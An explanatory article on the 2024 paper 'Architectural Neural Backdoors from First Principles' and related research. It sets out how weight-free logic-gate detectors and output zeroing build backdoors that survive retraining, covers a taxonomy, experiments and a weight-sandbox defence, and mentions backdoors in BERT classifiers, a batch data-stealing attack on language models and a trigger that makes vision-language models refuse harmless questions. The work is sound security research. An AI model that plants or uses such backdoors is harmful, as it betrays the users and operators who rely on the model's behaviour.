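# "Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles" by Langford, Shumailov and Co-authors

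## What an architectural backdoor is and why the paper was written

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024) is a computer security paper by Harry Langford, Ilia Shumailov, Yiren Zhao, Robert Mullins and Nicolas Papernot. It describes a way to tamper with a neural network by changing its design, without altering the training data or the learned weights. The researchers argue that an attacker can build hidden behaviour into the design, that this behaviour survives any amount of further training, and that people who read the code seldom notice it. The paper extends *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), which Mikel Bober-Irizar wrote with four of them.

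### Networks, weights and graphs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of operations on numbers. The photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, typically by multiplying them by other numbers and adding the products, then applies a simple fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score for each category, and the label is the category with the highest score.

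A neural network's architecture specifies which operations the network performs and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they usually start out random. Training runs the network on many examples with known answers, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. It doesn't change the architecture. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights, often somebody else's. Retraining from scratch discards all the weights and trains the same architecture again.

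Developers write an architecture as program code, commonly hundreds or thousands of lines long. To put a trained model into use, they often convert it into a computation graph, a list of the model's operations and the data flowing between them. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format for such graphs. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, explains that ONNX lets a model trained in one software framework run in others without being rewritten. An ONNX graph can contain only the operations that the format supports, so it offers far fewer ways to hide a backdoor than an ordinary program does.

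### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that an attacker can switch on by adding a chosen pattern, called the trigger, to the input. In Langford and colleagues' notation, a benign classifier *f* maps an input *x* to its correct output *y*, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*. The attacker wants a trigger τ such that *f*(*x* ⊕ τ) = ŷ, where ŷ is an output the attacker controls and ⊕ is the operation that adds the trigger to the input, such as pasting a small patch over one corner of an image. ŷ is one chosen output in a targeted attack and any wrong output in an untargeted one. Inputs without the trigger still produce *y*, so testing the model on ordinary data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

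The paper gives the example of a private road whose operator wants to monitor traffic by reading number plates automatically. The operator downloads a pre-trained model from a public library and fine-tunes it on the road's own data. A frequent user of the road, who wants to stay out of the records, has put a backdoored version of the model in that library. When a sticker is next to the plate, this version outputs an incorrect number. The driver needs only an untargeted backdoor, since any wrong number will do, but would need a targeted one to put the blame on a particular neighbour.

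The operator then hires a contractor to find and remove any backdoor. The contractor's usual remedies include fine-tuning with unusually large adjustments to the weights and, if that fails, retraining from scratch. Both change the weights but not the architecture, which is why the driver chose an architectural backdoor.

### Why the location matters

Most backdoors that researchers have studied are in a network's weights. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg introduced BadNets, in which the attacker plants the trigger in some of the training data, so that ordinary training produces weights that respond to it. Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin later described handcrafted backdoors, in which the attacker takes a trained network, identifies neurons that can change without harming normal performance, and edits their weights directly.

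Bober-Irizar and colleagues write a model as *M*(*A*, θ), with architecture *A* and weights θ. BadNets and handcrafted backdoors corrupt θ and leave *A* clean. Fine-tuning changes θ gradually, so it may weaken such a backdoor or miss it. Retraining from scratch replaces θ, which removes the backdoor. An architectural backdoor corrupts *A*, so it survives retraining, because users keep *A* when they downloaded the model for its design.

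This reasoning shows that the tampered part is still present after retraining, but not quite that it still works, because training might settle on values for the weights around it that happen to cancel its effect. Much of the difference between the 2023 paper and its successor is in how firmly each can rule this out.

### What the attacker and the user can do

Langford and colleagues adopt the earlier paper's threat model (its assumptions about what the attacker can do and what precautions the victim takes). The attacker can change only the file that defines the architecture, and may use only components that are common in machine learning. The attacker has no control over the user's data, the training process or the weights after training. The threat model also excludes arbitrary malicious code, partly because many users now store and distribute models in formats that cannot execute code.

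The user is fairly careful. They pick an architecture from a benchmark leaderboard or a recent paper, find an implementation online, and train it in their own environment on their own data. They check that it trains normally and reaches the accuracy they expect. They look through the definition for blatant violations, such as a line that tests for one specific input, and run scanners that search model files for malicious code. They run the model in isolation, so a bad definition can only change the model's behaviour. Finally, they compile it to a computation graph and deploy it.

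Bober-Irizar and colleagues had distinguished three kinds of user: one who runs the attacker's model unchanged, one who fine-tunes it, and one who keeps only the architecture and retrains from scratch. Backdoors stored in the weights threaten the first and sometimes the second. Langford and colleagues build their threat model around the third, who is the hardest to attack.

Langford and colleagues argue that the threat is realistic because of how people choose architectures. In conventional software, people question unexplained deviations, whereas machine learning involves what they call "a degree of alchemy", and people accept designs because they score well. Small discrepancies between implementations are normal, and hardly anyone checks them. For example, PyTorch's official version of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, differs from both the published description and a popular community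 version. Users don't often edit a third party's design, whether they load a predefined model from a hub, copy a definition from GitHub or download a pre-trained model with its architecture attached, because minor changes can considerably affect performance. Langford and colleagues also point to attacks on related parts of the supply chain, including a compromised dependency in PyTorch's nightly builds in late 2022 and malicious actors re-registering abandoned model names on Hugging Face.

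The attack works only if the definition comes from a source the attacker controls or can alter. Langford and colleagues concede that many implementations come from official sources, and the attack can't reach a user who writes the definition personally or can verify where it came from. They argue that attackers have the opportunity to use architectural backdoors, but cite no case of anyone using one against a real victim. The closest thing to field evidence came later and is ambiguous. Childress and colleagues report that a scanner from the security company Protect AI had flagged public models containing suspicious structures of this kind, but that no public analysis had shown that a trigger could activate them.

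### The 2023 design

Bober-Irizar and colleagues demonstrated the idea on AlexNet, an older image classifier with two main stages. The first extracts visual features and the second turns them into a label. A pooling layer between them shrinks the feature maps to a fixed size. The researchers replaced this layer with a modified one that also takes input directly from the original image.

The design depends on that extra path because an attacker who does not know the future weights cannot predict what a trigger will look like after several trainable layers have transformed it. In the raw pixels, the trigger looks the same whatever the weights are. The path carries those pixels to a trigger detector, the part of an architectural backdoor that computes whether the trigger is present. Their first detector reacted to a small block of white pixels, so any white area in a photograph could set it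 off. The improved one reacts only where very bright and very dark pixels occur in the same small region, as they do in a checkerboard three pixels wide.

The detector is supposed to output zero when there is no checkerboard, so adding its output to the features changes nothing. A checkerboard makes the output large enough to overwhelm the features, so the later layers work from corrupted values and the predicted label is little better than a guess. The detector does not rely on trained weights, and in the researchers' tests the effect survived retraining from scratch on a different dataset.

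### What it could not do

In the earlier design, the detector's output was often not exactly zero on clean images. Langford and colleagues call it faint detection when the output is close to "present" or "absent" but not exactly either, and it causes several of the weaknesses they list in that design. A network with such a detector has to adapt to a small constant leak during training, which slightly lowers its accuracy. The attacker also has to insert the backdoor before training, because adding it to a trained network disturbs weights that never adapted to the leak.

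Leakage during training can also cause the network to learn to counteract the backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that in some of their constructions, the trainable layers learned to disable the backdoor, for example by computing a function equal to the detector's output and subtracting it. The backdoor was therefore more likely to survive training if it had fewer false activations.

The other complaints concern how widely the attack could be applied. The earlier design recognised a checkerboard, but the paper that introduced it gave no procedure for building a detector for a different pattern, and the attack was untargeted. Langford and colleagues add that it relied on operations that ONNX does not support. This fits poorly with the design's threat model, which limited the attacker to components available at the graph level.

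Two of these criticisms need qualifying. The 2023 paper reports a targeted variant, in which the researchers routed the detector's signal to a single output neuron. They tested it on a classifier called VGG-11 with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. After retraining from scratch, triggered images always went to the chosen category, whichever it was. The researchers set the variant aside because an unusual output layer is much easier to spot by eye, so they kept the backdoor untargeted partly to conceal it. They also suggested that the trigger need not be a checkerboard, because components without weights could form logic gates, and these could implement "arbitrary detection logic", though they did not build such a detector.

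### What the follow-up claims

Langford and colleagues built a trigger detector from common components that contain no weights, using logic gates as the building blocks. Their central claim is that an attacker can do this for any chosen trigger, and that the resulting backdoor provably remains after retraining from scratch. They argue that because a perfect detector outputs exactly "absent" on every clean input, it does not reduce accuracy, and an attacker can insert it before or after training. They classify architectural backdoors, including the 2023 design, into twelve types according to how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and whether the attack is targeted. They also report a small user study in which participants correctly identified the backdoor in 37% of cases and, when choosing between two models, preferred the backdoored one in 33%. The paper ends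 with a set of defences.

In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Nicolas Küchler, Ivan Petrov, Conrad Grobler and Shumailov take a similar view. They call the first architectural backdoors "relatively weak" and credit the follow-up with a more potent and flexible attack. Shumailov co-wrote all three papers, so this is not an independent assessment.

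### Publication and versions

The predecessor appeared as a preprint dated 17 June 2022 and then, in 2023, at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. The preprint of "Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles" is dated 10 February 2024. The paper was formally published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, held in San Francisco from 12 to 15 May 2025. The proceedings list it in a session on attacks on machine learning, with the same title, authors and affiliations as the preprint (IEEE, 2025). The published version is on pages 1657 to 1675.

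The two versions may differ in content. The preprint's experiments mainly use CIFAR-10, but the survey by Childress and colleagues, citing the published version, describes an experiment on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, in which an architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs after retraining from scratch. The survey may be unreliable on this point, because it also describes the user study's participants as "professional reviewers", while the preprint lists eleven people from a university computer science department, ten of them undergraduates or PhD candidates. The figures for the paper, here and below, come from the 2024 preprint.

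## The mathematical argument that retraining cannot remove the backdoor

A backdoor is guaranteed to survive retraining only if its trigger detector contains no weights and no later choice of weights can undo the detector's connection to the network. Langford and colleagues build the detector from logic gates and connect it to the network by multiplication.

### Logic gates without weights

A logic gate takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. The NAND gate (short for "not and") returns 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Langford and colleagues write it with addition, subtraction and the sign function, which returns 1 for any positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for any negative number:

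NAND(*a*, *b*) = sign((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*))

Each bracket measures how far an input falls short of 1. The sum is zero only if neither falls short.

| *a* | *b* | (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) | NAND(*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula contains no weights, so the gate computes the same thing before, during and after training.

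Every other logic gate can be built from NAND gates alone. NAND(*a*, *a*) gives NOT *a*. Applying NOT to the output of a NAND gate gives AND, and feeding NOT *a* and NOT *b* into a NAND gate gives *a* OR *b*. NOT, AND and OR can together express any Boolean function, meaning any rule that maps a list of 0s and 1s to a single 0 or 1. Each row of the rule's truth table where the answer is 1 becomes an AND of all the inputs, with the inputs that are 0 in that row negated first. This expression is 1 for that row and no other, so joining the expressions with OR reproduces the whole table. A detector for one fixed pattern needs only one such expression, because its table has a single row with the answer 1.

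The sign function is only one way to make such a gate. Langford and colleagues ran a random search over common weight-free operations and found 1,067 exact NAND gates that use four operations, and 7,709 approximate ones.

### A three-pixel trigger

Suppose the trigger is a white pixel, a black pixel and another white pixel in a row, with white stored as 1 and black as 0. Calling the pixels *a*, *b* and *c*, the detector is

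*d* = (*a* AND NOT *b*) AND *c*

On the trigger (1, 0, 1), NOT *b* is 1. NAND(1, 1) is sign(0 + 0) = 0, so *a* AND NOT *b* is 1. Combining this with *c* = 1 repeats the calculation, so *d* = 1. If the middle pixel is white instead, NOT *b* is 0 and NAND(1, 0) is sign(0 + 1) = 1, so *a* AND NOT *b* is 0 and *d* = 0. The other six combinations of black and white also give 0. Larger triggers only need more gates. The paper illustrates the idea with four inputs, but the figure's caption gives the trigger as 1110, while the code responds to 1000.

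Now let the first pixel be 0.9, a very light grey. The first gate computes sign((1 − 0.9) + (1 − 1)) = sign(0.1) = 1, the same output as for a black pixel, so the detector does not detect the trigger. Even a value of 254/255, one step below white in an ordinary image file, has this effect. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the exact gates activate the backdoor only when the trigger matches exactly, so a slight alteration to the trigger is enough to prevent activation.

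This is a serious obstacle for the driver in the paper's example, whose sticker reaches the model through a camera. Lighting, angle, focus and compression all change pixel values, so the driver would need a detector that tolerates more variation. An attacker who submits an image file controls every pixel and doesn't have this problem.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a Boolean detector that depends less on exact values because it uses only the sign of each input number. It divides the inputs into *n* groups and checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, as a secret list specifies. A given input matches a randomly chosen list with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Changing a number's size without changing its sign has no effect, but flipping a single sign defeats the detector. In general, a detector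 that accepts more variants of a trigger is also more likely to accept an ordinary image, and the exact construction gives no guarantee about this tradeoff for a photographed sticker.

### Sharpening a faint detection

Approximate gates produce faint detections, the near-but-not-exact outputs that troubled the 2023 design. For instance, one of the three-operation gates from the random search returns about 0.013 where a true NAND returns 0. Langford and colleagues give a formula that turns an imprecise detector *d* into a nearly exact one, *d*∗. Let *v* be the value that *d* returns whenever the trigger is present, and let ReLU be the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Then

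*d*∗(*x*) = (1 − ReLU(*d*(*x*) − *v*))^α · (1 − ReLU(*v* − *d*(*x*)))^α

The first ReLU measures how far the detector's output lies above *v*, and the second how far it lies below. At least one is always zero, so when *d* is within 1 of *v*, the formula reduces to (1 − |*d* − *v*|)^α. This equals 1 when *d* is exactly *v* and is otherwise below 1, with a large α pushing it towards zero. With *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, α = 10 gives about 0.35 and α = 50 about 0.005. A leak of 0.1 from a clean image drops to 10⁻¹⁰ with α = 10. In the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, subtracting a number that small from 1 gives exactly 1, so the leak disappears.

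As printed, the formula works only if *d* stays within 1 of *v*. If *v* = 1 and *d* = 3, the first bracket becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and (−1)¹⁰ = 1, so the formula indicates a trigger where there is none. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers mention normalising a detector's output before raising it to a power, which could keep it within range.

Sharpening can't help with a clean input that produces exactly *v*, so Langford and colleagues assume that such inputs are rare. Sharpening also makes the detector stricter, so if a photographed sticker moves the output from 1 to 0.9, the detector treats the image much like a clean one. The formula suits a trigger that produces the same value every time, such as a fixed patch pasted over the same pixels.

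### Why no choice of weights removes it

Let *f* be the ordinary classifier, with all its trainable weights. The backdoored classifier is

*f*∗(*x*) = *f*(*x*) · (1 − *d*∗(*x*))

On a clean image *d*∗ is 0, so *f*∗ equals *f*. On a triggered image *d*∗ is 1, and every score is multiplied by zero, which gives zero whatever finite value the weights produce for *f*(*x*). This holds for every setting of the weights, including any reached by retraining from scratch, regardless of the data or training method the user chooses.

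Triggered images also have no influence on training. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient that passes back through the multiplication is multiplied by 1 − *d*∗(*x*), which is zero when the trigger is present. So even if a user discovered the trigger, training on triggered images with the correct labels would not change the classifier's weights.

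However, the multiplication can change the label only if *d*∗ reaches 1, which makes every score zero. If *d*∗ is only 0.35, every score shrinks to 65% of its normal value and the highest score is still the highest, so the classifier is less confident but gives the same label.

In the 2023 design, by contrast, the layers after the detector could learn to cancel its signal. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore concluded that a durable backdoor needs a path from input to output with no trainable parameters that could cancel the signal. In their own AlexNet design, however, the signal still passes through trainable layers before reaching the output.

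One of their side experiments shows what happens without such a path. They modified DARTS, a program that searches for good architectures automatically, to favour architectures that did worse on images containing a trigger. On images of handwritten digits, the search found some, but the trigger's effect was too small to change many predictions, and fine-tuning erased it within a few passes through the data. The only backdoors from this search that survived responded to values outside the normal range, such as negative pixels in data where every pixel is positive. Ordinary training images could not activate these backdoors, so training did not correct them.

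An earlier proof of persistence, by Goldwasser and colleagues, protects the weights instead. They show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The new network runs three copies of the original side by side and takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, so it can't change the result, and every gradient is zero. This protects one particular set of weights from fine-tuning, but the protection ends if the user retrains from scratch. Langford and colleagues' guarantee covers that case because it doesn't refer to any particular weights.

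### The conditions and the outcome

The proof holds under three conditions:

- The input reaches the detector unaltered. A trainable layer in front of the detector, or a step that resizes or compresses the image, can change the pixel values that the gates compare.
- The added operations stay in place. A user who deletes them, or writes the architecture afresh, removes the backdoor.
- Nothing trainable follows the multiplication. A final layer with a trainable offset would turn the zeros into that offset.

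Violating the last condition does the attacker limited harm, because a layer that receives the same zeros for every triggered image can't tell what was in the picture. The model would therefore give the same answer for all of them, unless another connection carried information around the zeroed point. Altering the input is the more promising defence. Langford and colleagues' weight sandbox, which surrounds the model with trainable layers, relies largely on distorting the trigger before it reaches the detector.

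The proof shows that the network outputs zero for every category, so all the categories tie and the label depends on how the software breaks ties. This would be enough for the driver who wants any wrong number, but not for one who wants a neighbour's number in order to blame them.

Similar reasoning can apply to a backdoor that forces an output the attacker chose, if the detector connects to the network differently. Goldwasser and colleagues use a switch that passes on the network's own answer when the detector is off and the attacker's answer when it is on. In the paper's four-input illustration, Langford and colleagues shift the scores so that the highest is zero and then, if the trigger is present, raise the score of one chosen category to at least 1, so that category has the highest score whatever the weights are. Neither argument proves this for every kind of architectural backdoor,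 and some kinds depend on what the network learns.

### Twelve types of backdoor

According to Langford and colleagues, any successful architectural backdoor has to detect the trigger, carry a signal onwards and feed it into a later part of the network. It has to detect the trigger in a semantically meaningful representation, a form of the input whose attributes the attacker can interpret without knowing the trained weights. Raw pixels qualify, and so does the output of a pre-trained image network with frozen weights, since the attacker can study that network in advance.

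The researchers also count a classifier's own output scores, because each score stands for a known category. This stretches the idea somewhat, since the scores have their expected meaning only after successful training. A detector that reads them therefore can't have a guarantee that holds for all possible weights.

The taxonomy sorts backdoors by method of detection (two options), path of the signal (three) and goal (two), which makes twelve types.

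A constant-based detector compares the input with fixed numbers stored in the computation graph. An operator-based detector stores no such numbers and instead uses operations such as pooling, slicing and activation functions. It can calculate any constants it needs while the model runs, for example by subtracting a value from itself to get 0. Storing the pattern is more direct, but an inspector could question the stored numbers.

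The signal can take a separate, shared or interleaved path through the network. A separate path, as in the 2023 design, gives the signal its own connection. The network's layers can't corrupt it, so it can take any form, but the extra branch may be visible in a diagram of the graph. On a shared path, the signal travels inside the data the network is processing. This needs no extra branch, but the attacker has to avoid damaging clean inputs and choose a signal that will have the intended effect on later layers. An interleaved path alternates between the two, leaving and rejoining the network's main path, and uses several detectors that work together. Langford and colleagues consider it difficult to build and potentially very difficult to detect.

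The choice between a targeted and an untargeted attack matters most on a shared path. An untargeted attack can simply destroy the input, but a targeted attack must produce features that the later layers will recognise as the chosen category.

| Path | Goal | Effect when the trigger is present | Added components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Targeted | Changes the output scores | Fixed number |
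| Separate | Untargeted | Corrupts the internal features | Fixed number |
| Shared | Targeted | Transforms the features towards the target (operators) or replaces them with a constant (constants) | Grows with the complexity of the dataset (operators); fixed number (constants) |
| Shared | Untargeted | Destroys the input | Fixed number |
| Interleaved | Either | Several detectors act together | Grows with the size of the network |

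The zeroing proof applies to separate, untargeted backdoors. It extends to a shared-path backdoor that replaces the whole input with a constant, because the network then gives every triggered image the same output. The success of a targeted backdoor on a shared path, however, depends on how the trained layers process the substituted features, and interleaved signals pass through trainable layers between detectors. The evidence that these types survive retraining comes from experiments, in which Langford and colleagues implemented all twelve types of backdoor and report that each one worked.

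### Whether the twelve types are complete

An appendix to the paper states that "all backdoors are classifiable" under this scheme. Küchler, Shumailov and their co-authors disagree, writing in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that their backdoor falls outside the categories.

The attack exploits servers that process several users' requests in a batch. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate values for each piece of text. The attack's detector adds up some of these values from the attacker's prompt and compares the total with a stored number. If they match, the model copies data between the attacker's request and another user's.

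The values this detector checks are not a semantically meaningful representation in Langford and colleagues' sense, although the stored number makes the detector look constant-based. The values depend on the trained weights, and the attacker obtains the number by running the trigger phrase through the finished model. Retraining would change the values and leave the number out of date, so this backdoor lacks the durability that Langford and colleagues set out to prove. Its goal also fits the taxonomy poorly, because "targeted" and "untargeted" describe what happens to the answer for the triggered input, not the theft of another user's answer.

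Childress and colleagues classify the attack as a "distributed / interleaved" trigger in their own taxonomy, which they describe as adapted from Langford and colleagues'. Both taxonomies have twelve entries, but the entries in the new one are different and are sorted mainly by how the attacker inserts the backdoor: into the architecture itself, through a compiler, through automated architecture search, or by a combination of methods. The label still doesn't suit the attack well, because an interleaved backdoor in the original sense needs several detectors along the signal's route, and this attack makes only one check.

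The original paper contains counterexamples too. Langford and colleagues mention that an attacker might want to stop a model from training, activate a backdoor in the hardware or deny service, but their third axis covers none of these goals. Their definition of an architectural backdoor also includes designs that bias a network implicitly, such as the architectures that Bober-Irizar and colleagues found with DARTS. Those architectures did worse on triggered images because of their wiring and had no distinct detector to classify. The claim of completeness is more plausible for backdoors that have an explicit detector and change a model's answer to the attacker's own input.

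## The experiments on accuracy, retraining and cost

The survival proof covers only some of the twelve types of backdoor, and the figures for a model's accuracy and speed come only from experiments. Most of the experiments measure ordinary accuracy, which is the share of clean images that a model labels correctly, and triggered accuracy, which is the same share when every image contains the trigger. A successful untargeted backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy high and lowers triggered accuracy to the level of guessing.

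### Retraining on a new dataset

The 2023 paper by Bober-Irizar and colleagues contains the most direct test of persistence. They trained VGG-11 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of backdoor: BadNets, handcrafted and their own architectural design. They then reset all the weights, as a cautious user would, and trained the models on a new task using IMDB-Wiki, a collection of celebrities' faces. They ran the training 50 times for each attack to see how much the results varied.

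After retraining, the trigger affected the BadNets and handcrafted models no more than it affected models that had never had a backdoor, but it reduced the accuracy of models with the architectural backdoor to chance. The paper describes this drop as eightfold in one passage and tenfold in another. The architectural backdoor also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs.

The trigger caused the retrained model to label every face as Will Smith, as one would expect if the detector's signal overwhelms the features.

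The design modestly reduced ordinary accuracy. The backdoored model still named four clean example photographs correctly, but its confidence in one of them was 37%, compared with 91% for a clean model.

The researchers also tested fine-tuning by adapting a model for German traffic signs to a much smaller set of Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, but the architectural backdoor remained.

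### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Langford and colleagues compare their design with the earlier attacks on AlexNet. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing gives about 10%.

| Attack | Ordinary accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| 2023 architectural design | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| New architectural design | 81.4% | 10.0% |

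These figures apply to a user who runs the attacker's trained model unchanged, so they do not test retraining. In this setting, BadNets does about as well as either architectural design. Each row also shows the best of 50 training runs. An attacker who supplies the weights can choose the best run, but a user who retrains the model gets the result of a single run.

The first four rows repeat the 2023 paper's results, and only the last is new. The 2023 paper names VGG-11 as the model in its evaluation, but the follow-up labels the same figures AlexNet, so the rows may not be strictly comparable. Even if they are, a gap of 1.2 percentage points between two selected runs is weak evidence that the new design avoids the old one's loss of accuracy. A separate experiment gives much stronger evidence.

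### Identical weights

Langford and colleagues built all twelve types of backdoor into models and trained them on CIFAR-10. They report that every type had a 100% attack success rate and caused no loss of ordinary accuracy. Because the backdoors were in place before training, the results also show that they work after training from random weights, including the types that the proof doesn't cover. The test is narrower than the 2023 one because it uses a single dataset and reports one figure per type, with no measure of variation.

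The 100% success rate is probably the share of triggered images on which the backdoor took effect, rather than the share that received a wrong label. In the AlexNet comparison, a model with an untargeted backdoor still labelled 10% of triggered images correctly by chance.

The researchers then checked whether the backdoors had changed what the networks learned. They trained clean and backdoored models separately from the same seed, the starting value for generating random numbers, so that both could begin with the same weights and process the images in the same order. They also switched off operations whose results can vary between runs. The clean and backdoored models finished training with identical weights, bit for bit.

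This is what an exact detector should produce. On a clean image its output is 0, so the backdoor adds 0 to the network's values or multiplies them by 1. The backdoored and clean models therefore compute the same scores and the same error, and each training step adjusts their weights by the same amounts. Their weights remain equal throughout training, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor.

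A detector that gives even a small nonzero output on clean images breaks this chain, because that output changes the error and therefore the next adjustment to the weights. Langford and colleagues trained networks for ten passes through CIFAR-10 with detectors of varying quality. The imperfect detectors led to different final weights, but accuracy fell by less than 2% even when the detector's average output on clean images was 0.1. A user would be unlikely to notice the drop without a clean copy of the same model for comparison.

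### Adding a backdoor to a trained model

An attacker may also want to add a backdoor to an already trained network. In that case, the weights cannot adapt to a leak. To measure the damage, Langford and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes, reaching 92.96% accuracy, and loaded its weights into backdoored versions of the architecture.

| Backdoor (all operator-based) | Average leak 0.001 | Average leak 0.01 | Average leak 0.1 |
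|---|---|---|---|
| Shared path, targeted | 92.97% | 93.01% | 90.76% |
| Separate path, untargeted | 92.96% | 92.96% | 92.96% |
| Interleaved path, targeted | 92.97% | 92.96% | 93.06% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, for a shared-path backdoor with the largest leak. On a shared path, a leak alters the features that every later layer processes. The researchers found no loss with exact detectors. The slight gains elsewhere amount to at most ten of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and are probably noise. The table contains only ordinary accuracy, so it shows that inserting a backdoor does little harm to the model but doesn't measure how often the backdoors worked.

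### Running time and code

The extra operations take time whether or not the trigger is present. Langford and colleagues measured how much longer each backdoored model took to process an input and how many lines of code a minimal implementation added.

| Path and goal | Extra time, operator-based | Extra time, constant-based | Extra lines (operator / constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, targeted | 11,380% | 4.5% | 100+ / 100+ |
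| Shared, untargeted | 3.5% | 4.4% | 6 / 8 |
| Separate, targeted | 6.0% | 4.6% | 7 / 8 |
| Separate, untargeted | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6 / 9 |
| Interleaved, targeted | 7.7% | 6.2% | 20 / 16 |
| Interleaved, untargeted | 8.0% | 6.4% | 22 / 15 |

For eleven of the twelve types, the slowdown is between 3.5% and 8%, which a user could easily attribute to hardware or software differences. The other type makes the model about 115 times slower and needs an exceptional amount of memory, so it works in a laboratory but would be hard to disguise as a normal model. The paper's text reports a median slowdown of 5.4% and a median of 9 lines of code, but the medians of the listed values are 5.7% and 12.

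### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these measurements come from small image classifiers working on pictures 32 pixels wide. Langford and colleagues also wrote backdoored versions of six other architectures for their user study, but the preprint gives no attack success rates for them.

Langford, Shumailov and their co-authors used the checkerboard trigger in all their experiments, to stay compatible with the earlier work. The claim that an attacker can choose any trigger therefore rests on the logic-gate construction. No experiment involves a trigger that reaches the model through a camera, as the driver's sticker would.

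Childress and colleagues attribute an ImageNet experiment to the published version, so it may include a test on larger images. They add that a BadNets backdoor fell below 2% in the same comparison.

### Backdoors found by automated search

A person designed the detector in each of the backdoors above. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also ran an automated search with DARTS, but it produced little that survived fine-tuning. They blamed the limited range of architectures that DARTS can express.

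*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports more durable results from a method called EVAS, which searches 15,625 small architectures built from five common operations. A second neural network, the trigger generator, produces a different trigger for each image, and the search favours architectures for which such a generator should be easy to train. The attack is targeted, so it succeeds when the model assigns a triggered image to the attacker's chosen category.

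To test persistence, the researchers kept the generator fixed while they fine-tuned the classifier on clean data or retrained it from scratch with new random weights. They did the same with ResNet18 and two randomly chosen architectures. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Architecture | Initially | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by EVAS | 81.5% | 74.4% | 64.6% |
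| ResNet18 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 31.2% |
| Random I | 53.2% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| Random II | 47.0% | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The searched architecture is the most vulnerable at every stage. But the attack also worked on more than half of triggered images with an untampered ResNet18, so much of its success comes from the generator fooling ordinary networks. The attack also persisted in the second random architecture, where its success rate fell by only two percentage points after retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the searched architecture's advantage over ResNet18 after retraining shrank to about five points (49.5% against 44.4%).

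EVAS therefore found an architecture with a lasting weakness, a looser kind of backdoor than one that provably responds to a fixed trigger. EVAS also searched a small space of architectures, which suggests that the failure with DARTS may have come as much from requiring the same checkerboard on every image as from the range of available architectures.

### Language and vision-language models

Later researchers have extended architectural backdoors beyond image classifiers, but there is less evidence that the backdoors persist in these other models. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) tested text classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 language model. A trigger word cut accuracy from 92.6% to 23.6% on a task with six emotions, and from 86.2% to 9.3% on one with twenty financial topics. The effect was weaker on two-category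 tasks such as judging film reviews, where accuracy fell from 90.9% to 60.9%, because a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time.

Miah and Bi then fine-tuned their models on new datasets, using three pairings of old and new tasks. With the architectural backdoor, triggered accuracy barely changed, while a backdoor planted through poisoned training data lost most of its effect. Before fine-tuning, data poisoning had been the stronger attack on two of the three original datasets. As with the image classifiers, the architectural backdoor had an advantage only after the weights changed.

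*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates on current models without loss of ordinary accuracy. Among models that answer questions about images, Qwen3-VL refused all harmless questions on two datasets when the trigger was present, and LLaVA-1.5 refused 98.7% and 99.8%. The effect on image generators varied more. With the trigger in ordinary picture captions, a checking model detected violence in 27% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 91% of those from FLUX-1, compared with almost none without the trigger.

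These rates describe models with their original weights. Briglia and colleagues argue that the backdoor's detector will survive fine-tuning because it contains no trainable parts. Langford and colleagues reason the same way, but this argument covers only detection. The backdoor's effect depends on fixed numbers that the attacker calculates from the trained model's internal values. Retraining from scratch would change what those values mean, so the trigger would still activate the backdoor but probably wouldn't produce the intended behaviour. The steering attack in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* depends on the model's internal values in a similar way, because the attacker must first find a suitable direction in them.

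### The weight sandbox

If retraining the network can't remove a backdoor, a user can try to change the input that reaches the backdoor. Langford and colleagues designed their weight sandbox to do this. In their example, a trainable layer before the model recombines the colour values of each pixel, and another after the model recombines the output scores. Training adjusts both layers for the user's task.

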